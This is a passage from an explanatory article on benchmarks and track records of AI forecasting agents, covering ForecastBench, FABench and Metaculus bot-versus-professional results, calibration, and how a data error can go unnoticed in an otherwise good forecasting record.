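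On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the same scores, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than that price, so an agent that copied it would have outscored most of them. After allowing for the number of comparisons, the analysis found that no forecaster had clearly beaten the price, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Parity on these questions is therefore only weak evidence that AI systems can forecast well where there is no market to copy, as in the clinic study.

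FABench is more informative on this point because it blocks prediction-market websites. On its 54 questions with a matching Polymarket price, six of the eight agents scored about as well as the market. That is encouraging for agents working without a price, but the sample is small and all the questions started from the same date.

The forecasting platform Metaculus pits a team of the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters on new questions. The bots lost by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points (95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead). By summer it had shrunk to 0.26, far too small to distinguish from chance, as Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). People still took the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The parity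 applies to the best AI systems, so someone who picks an agent without checking its record can't assume it forecasts as well as the professionals.

### One forecast from a good forecaster

An agent's average score combines questions it handles well with questions it handles badly. In FABench, the agents' average scores ranged from 49 for culture to 63 for health, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. An agent with a good overall record could therefore do no better than answering 50% every time on the subject somebody asks about.

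A good forecaster also gets many individual questions wrong. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 70% is on the wrong side 30% of the time, and each of those forecasts scores worse than 50% would have. On about a quarter of FABench's questions, the agents scored worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Some of those scores come from real mistakes, such as the mixed-up coins, but a bad score alone doesn't show that the agents made one.

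One surprising outcome also doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would, that year, solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. An event with a true 5% chance still happens one time in twenty. Stronger evidence against the forecasters is that they have underestimated AI progress year after year. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that their methods don't suit this subject, even though the same people forecast well elsewhere.

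Unlike most of the questions in these tests, the clinic forecast is conditional, because it predicts what would happen if the health service sent reminders. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems have probably improved since, but the experts Alexander spoke to wouldn't guess how AI now compares with an average smart person on such questions.

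An agent's track record cannot reveal a mistake in the data behind a new forecast. If chance were the only uncertainty, the correct counts would imply about a 68% chance that reminders prevent at least 600 missed appointments in 50,000, while the incorrect counts in the joined table would imply about 97%. An agent with an excellent record would report 97% in good faith, and one failure would hardly damage that record. If its Brier score had averaged 0.16 over 100 earlier forecasts, being wrong at 97% would raise the average only to about 0.17.
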